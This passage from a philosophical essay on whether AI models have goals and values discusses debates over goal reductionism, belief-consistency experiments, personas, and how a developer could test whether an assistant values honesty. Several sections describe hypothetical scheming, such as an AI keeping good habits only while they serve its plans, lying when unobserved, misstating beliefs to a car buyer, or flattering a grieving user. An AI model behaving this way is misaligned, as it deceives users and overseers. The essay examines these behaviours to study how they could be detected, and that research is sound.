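Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that people sometimes act on goals they explicitly represent. For example, he might buy a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and has worked out that the ticket will get him there. He worried that goal reductionism leaves out this kind of explanation. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a very thin sense, but said that an AI that reasoned strategically about explicit goals, as people do, would have goals in a fuller sense. Belrose and Pope's side answered that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

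That answer leaves less disagreement than the labels suggest, though it is still unclear whether such a goal causes anything. Suppose a language model writes "I need to be in New York by Friday" before it books a ticket. A researcher could change "New York" to "Boston" in that sentence and let the model continue. If the model then books to Boston, the written goal affected its behaviour, even if thousands of habits produced the sentence and carried it out. If it still books to New York, the sentence probably only described a decision the model had already made.

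### Scattered goals and coherent behaviour

An AI may pursue a goal coherently even if the goal is scattered across its parts. The chooser, for example, picks consistently from every menu although no part of it contains its ranking. Storing a goal in one place also doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it coherently. The hospital planner has a separate, explicit score for lawsuits, yet it doesn't consistently avoid them.

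Carlsmith makes a similar point about people, whose messy motives have not stopped them from seeking power. But he thinks messy systems are likely to be less reliable outside the conditions that shaped them. A trader with excellent instincts about bonds may do badly with cryptocurrency. An AI's apparent honesty could fail in the same way if it consisted only of habits of citing sources and admitting uncertainty. Neither habit would apply when a client asked it to mislead the other side in a negotiation.

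Belrose and Pope expect training data to be a good guide to an AI's goals, though they say it is an open question which patterns in the data the AI will follow in unfamiliar situations. A reader's comment on their essay gives the example of an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the training data fitted both going right and going to the coin, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem.

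Scheming may require a cleaner kind of goal than ordinary good behaviour does. As Carlsmith explains, a helpful assistant could earn most of its reward through good habits, whereas a schemer would have to keep its habits only while it calculated that they served its plans. This kind of scheming is therefore less likely if an AI's goals are scattered among local habits, but the AI might still pursue some other unwanted aim.

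According to Daily Nous (2025), Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models reported that Claude had consistent preferences across several kinds of experiment. It avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm, and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations. This counts against the idea that each experiment set off a separate habit. But Anthropic was testing its own model, with help from Eleos AI, and a preference for helpful conversations is close to what it trains its models to have.

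In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a more demanding test, although it concerned beliefs rather than goals. They asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had kidney disease, which player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments would turn out. For each case, a model answered sixteen prompts, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision. The researchers then tried to explain all sixteen answers with one number, the model's degree of belief.

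For the most capable models, the researchers could infer the number from some of a model's answers and then usually predict the others, explaining 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. They could also predict answers to kinds of prompt and subject areas that they hadn't used to fit the method. Adding a second number for each case didn't detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

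The decisions came in different forms that should lead to the same choice. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one in three. Another offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't, which breaks even at that probability. Weaker models often bet only at higher confidence. The wording had little effect on the strongest models, which came closest to following the stated payoffs.

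Smolin and Wilder found something a little like a goal slot. They could change a capable model's goal by changing the prompt, while the model drew on the same belief. But the payoffs in a prompt are goals that a user supplies, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own values are as easy to replace. Every test was also a single decision, so the results don't show that a model would be equally consistent over a long task.

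### What has the value

A value has to belong to something. A company may use one set of weights in millions of conversations and have it play a patient tutor in one and a villain in another. When the company says its model is honest, it isn't obvious whether it is describing the weights, the model in a single conversation, or one of the characters.

Smolin and Wilder report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants, consider a view close to Dennett's, on which a system has exactly the beliefs and desires that predict its actions well enough. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that for language models this means looking for something whose behaviour a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires can predict, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that the trained network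 doesn't qualify, since no single set of desires predicts what it does in all its conversations.

The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says a system has "quasi-desires" if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing desires, whether or not they are real ones. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to say whether these desires are real. That may be so, but someone who only wants to predict what a model will do can leave the question open.

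According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers considers several candidates for what has these quasi-desires. Besides the network, he considers the hardware, but servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive messages of one conversation, and a single server may handle many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But some services switch models during a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances that each continue the conversation from the one before.

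Beckmann and Butlin reject the thread because switching models partway through a conversation replaces the inner states. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began writing the line. If another model took over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan. It would have to build its own inner states by reading the conversation, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

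Values such as honesty are also hard to ascribe to a thread. If an honest model hands a conversation over to a dishonest one, the thread has no single value that explains what both of them say. A virtual instance is more uniform, but it may end after two messages. We can still ask what it would have said in other circumstances, though much of the answer depends on the weights and instructions it shares with other conversations.

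A persona may therefore be the best candidate for having values. Beckmann and Butlin use the word only for characters stable enough to recognise again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Developers seem to aim for something like this. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models with a written constitution that describes a character and its values. The persona experiments are also consistent with this view, since the model used the same preference vector for characters with opposite tastes.

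There is evidence that personas are more than passing roles. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who asked three models to play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the characters in Gemma 2, while Qwen 3 needed eight and Llama 3.3 needed nineteen. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles similar to the default assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as demon and ghost. The method doesn't show that each character has stable values, because averaging removes the differences between a character's answers.

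Conversations can also change a persona's attitudes. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Researchers could test honesty in the same way. If honesty varied little between conversations but a lot between personas, we should ascribe it to the persona. If the model kept stepping out of character to correct its lies even when it played a con artist, we could ascribe honesty to the trained network.

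A value could also be ascribed to a group of agents. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described what seemed to have motivated a large group of agents. That motive could have belonged to each agent, to the model behind them or to the group. Researchers would have to test agents both alone and together, because populations of models can show a bias that is hard to see in one copy's first choice. If one agent pursued the same aim without messages from the others, there would be no need to ascribe that aim to the group.

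### Saying that a model values honesty

Suppose a developer says its assistant values honesty. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends this kind of talk, arguing that everyday practice gives us a reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, though further evidence can defeat that reason. The evidence the developer needs depends on what it thinks a value has to be.

On any view, showing that an assistant lied first requires establishing what it believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, a test of whether models lie, assumes that researchers can find out what a model believes. In the most capable models, a single stated probability was over 90 per cent as useful for predicting the model's other answers as all the remaining evidence combined. But those models had no obvious reason to lie, and a dishonest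 model might misstate its probabilities too.

An AI system's decisions could show that it is lying about what it believes. Suppose an assistant selling a used car tells the buyer that the car has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down within a year. In a separate test, the assistant accepts a bet that wins two points if the car breaks down in that time and loses one if it doesn't. If the assistant believed what it told the buyer, it would expect to lose 0.7 points on average. One such bet might be a mistake, but if the assistant's bets regularly implied a higher risk than it admitted to buyers, it would probably be lying.

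A developer who thinks a stable pattern of choice is enough can rely on tests like these. The tests should include situations unlike those in training, and situations where a lie would help the assistant do its task. If the assistant stays honest in all of them, the developer may say that it values honesty, at least in situations of those kinds. However, a schemer would also pass. It wouldn't really have the pattern, since it would lie if it expected to get away with it, but researchers can't safely create every situation in which it would lie. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues more generally that good motives have to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones on the first try that matters.

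If the developer thinks a distributed state can be a cause, it also has to look inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The developer would look for a state that tracks how much the assistant favours telling the truth, and check whether changing that state makes the assistant more or less willing to give unwelcome news. Researchers could also stop the assistant from representing itself as being in a test. If it then began to lie, its earlier honesty depended on the belief that someone was watching.

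Someone who thinks that only a discrete state can explain behaviour will also require the developer to change the assistant's honesty without changing its other values or its knowledge. If every intervention that made the assistant less honest also made it cruel, the developer could still claim that the assistant had a good character, but not that a separate value of honesty explained its answers.

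On the view that only the parts explain behaviour, saying that an assistant "values honesty" is at best shorthand. The developer should instead say which parts lead the assistant to tell the truth, when they are active and what competes with them. Suppose a user shows the assistant a bad poem. A tendency to correct faults gives four points to an honest opinion, and a tendency to be kind gives three to praise, so the assistant says the poem needs work. If the user mentions that she wrote it for her mother's funeral, the tendency to be kind gives praise six points, and the assistant tells her the poem is wonderful. To support this account, the developer would have to predict such lapses, then weaken the tendency to be kind and show that the assistant now gives its honest opinion of the poem.
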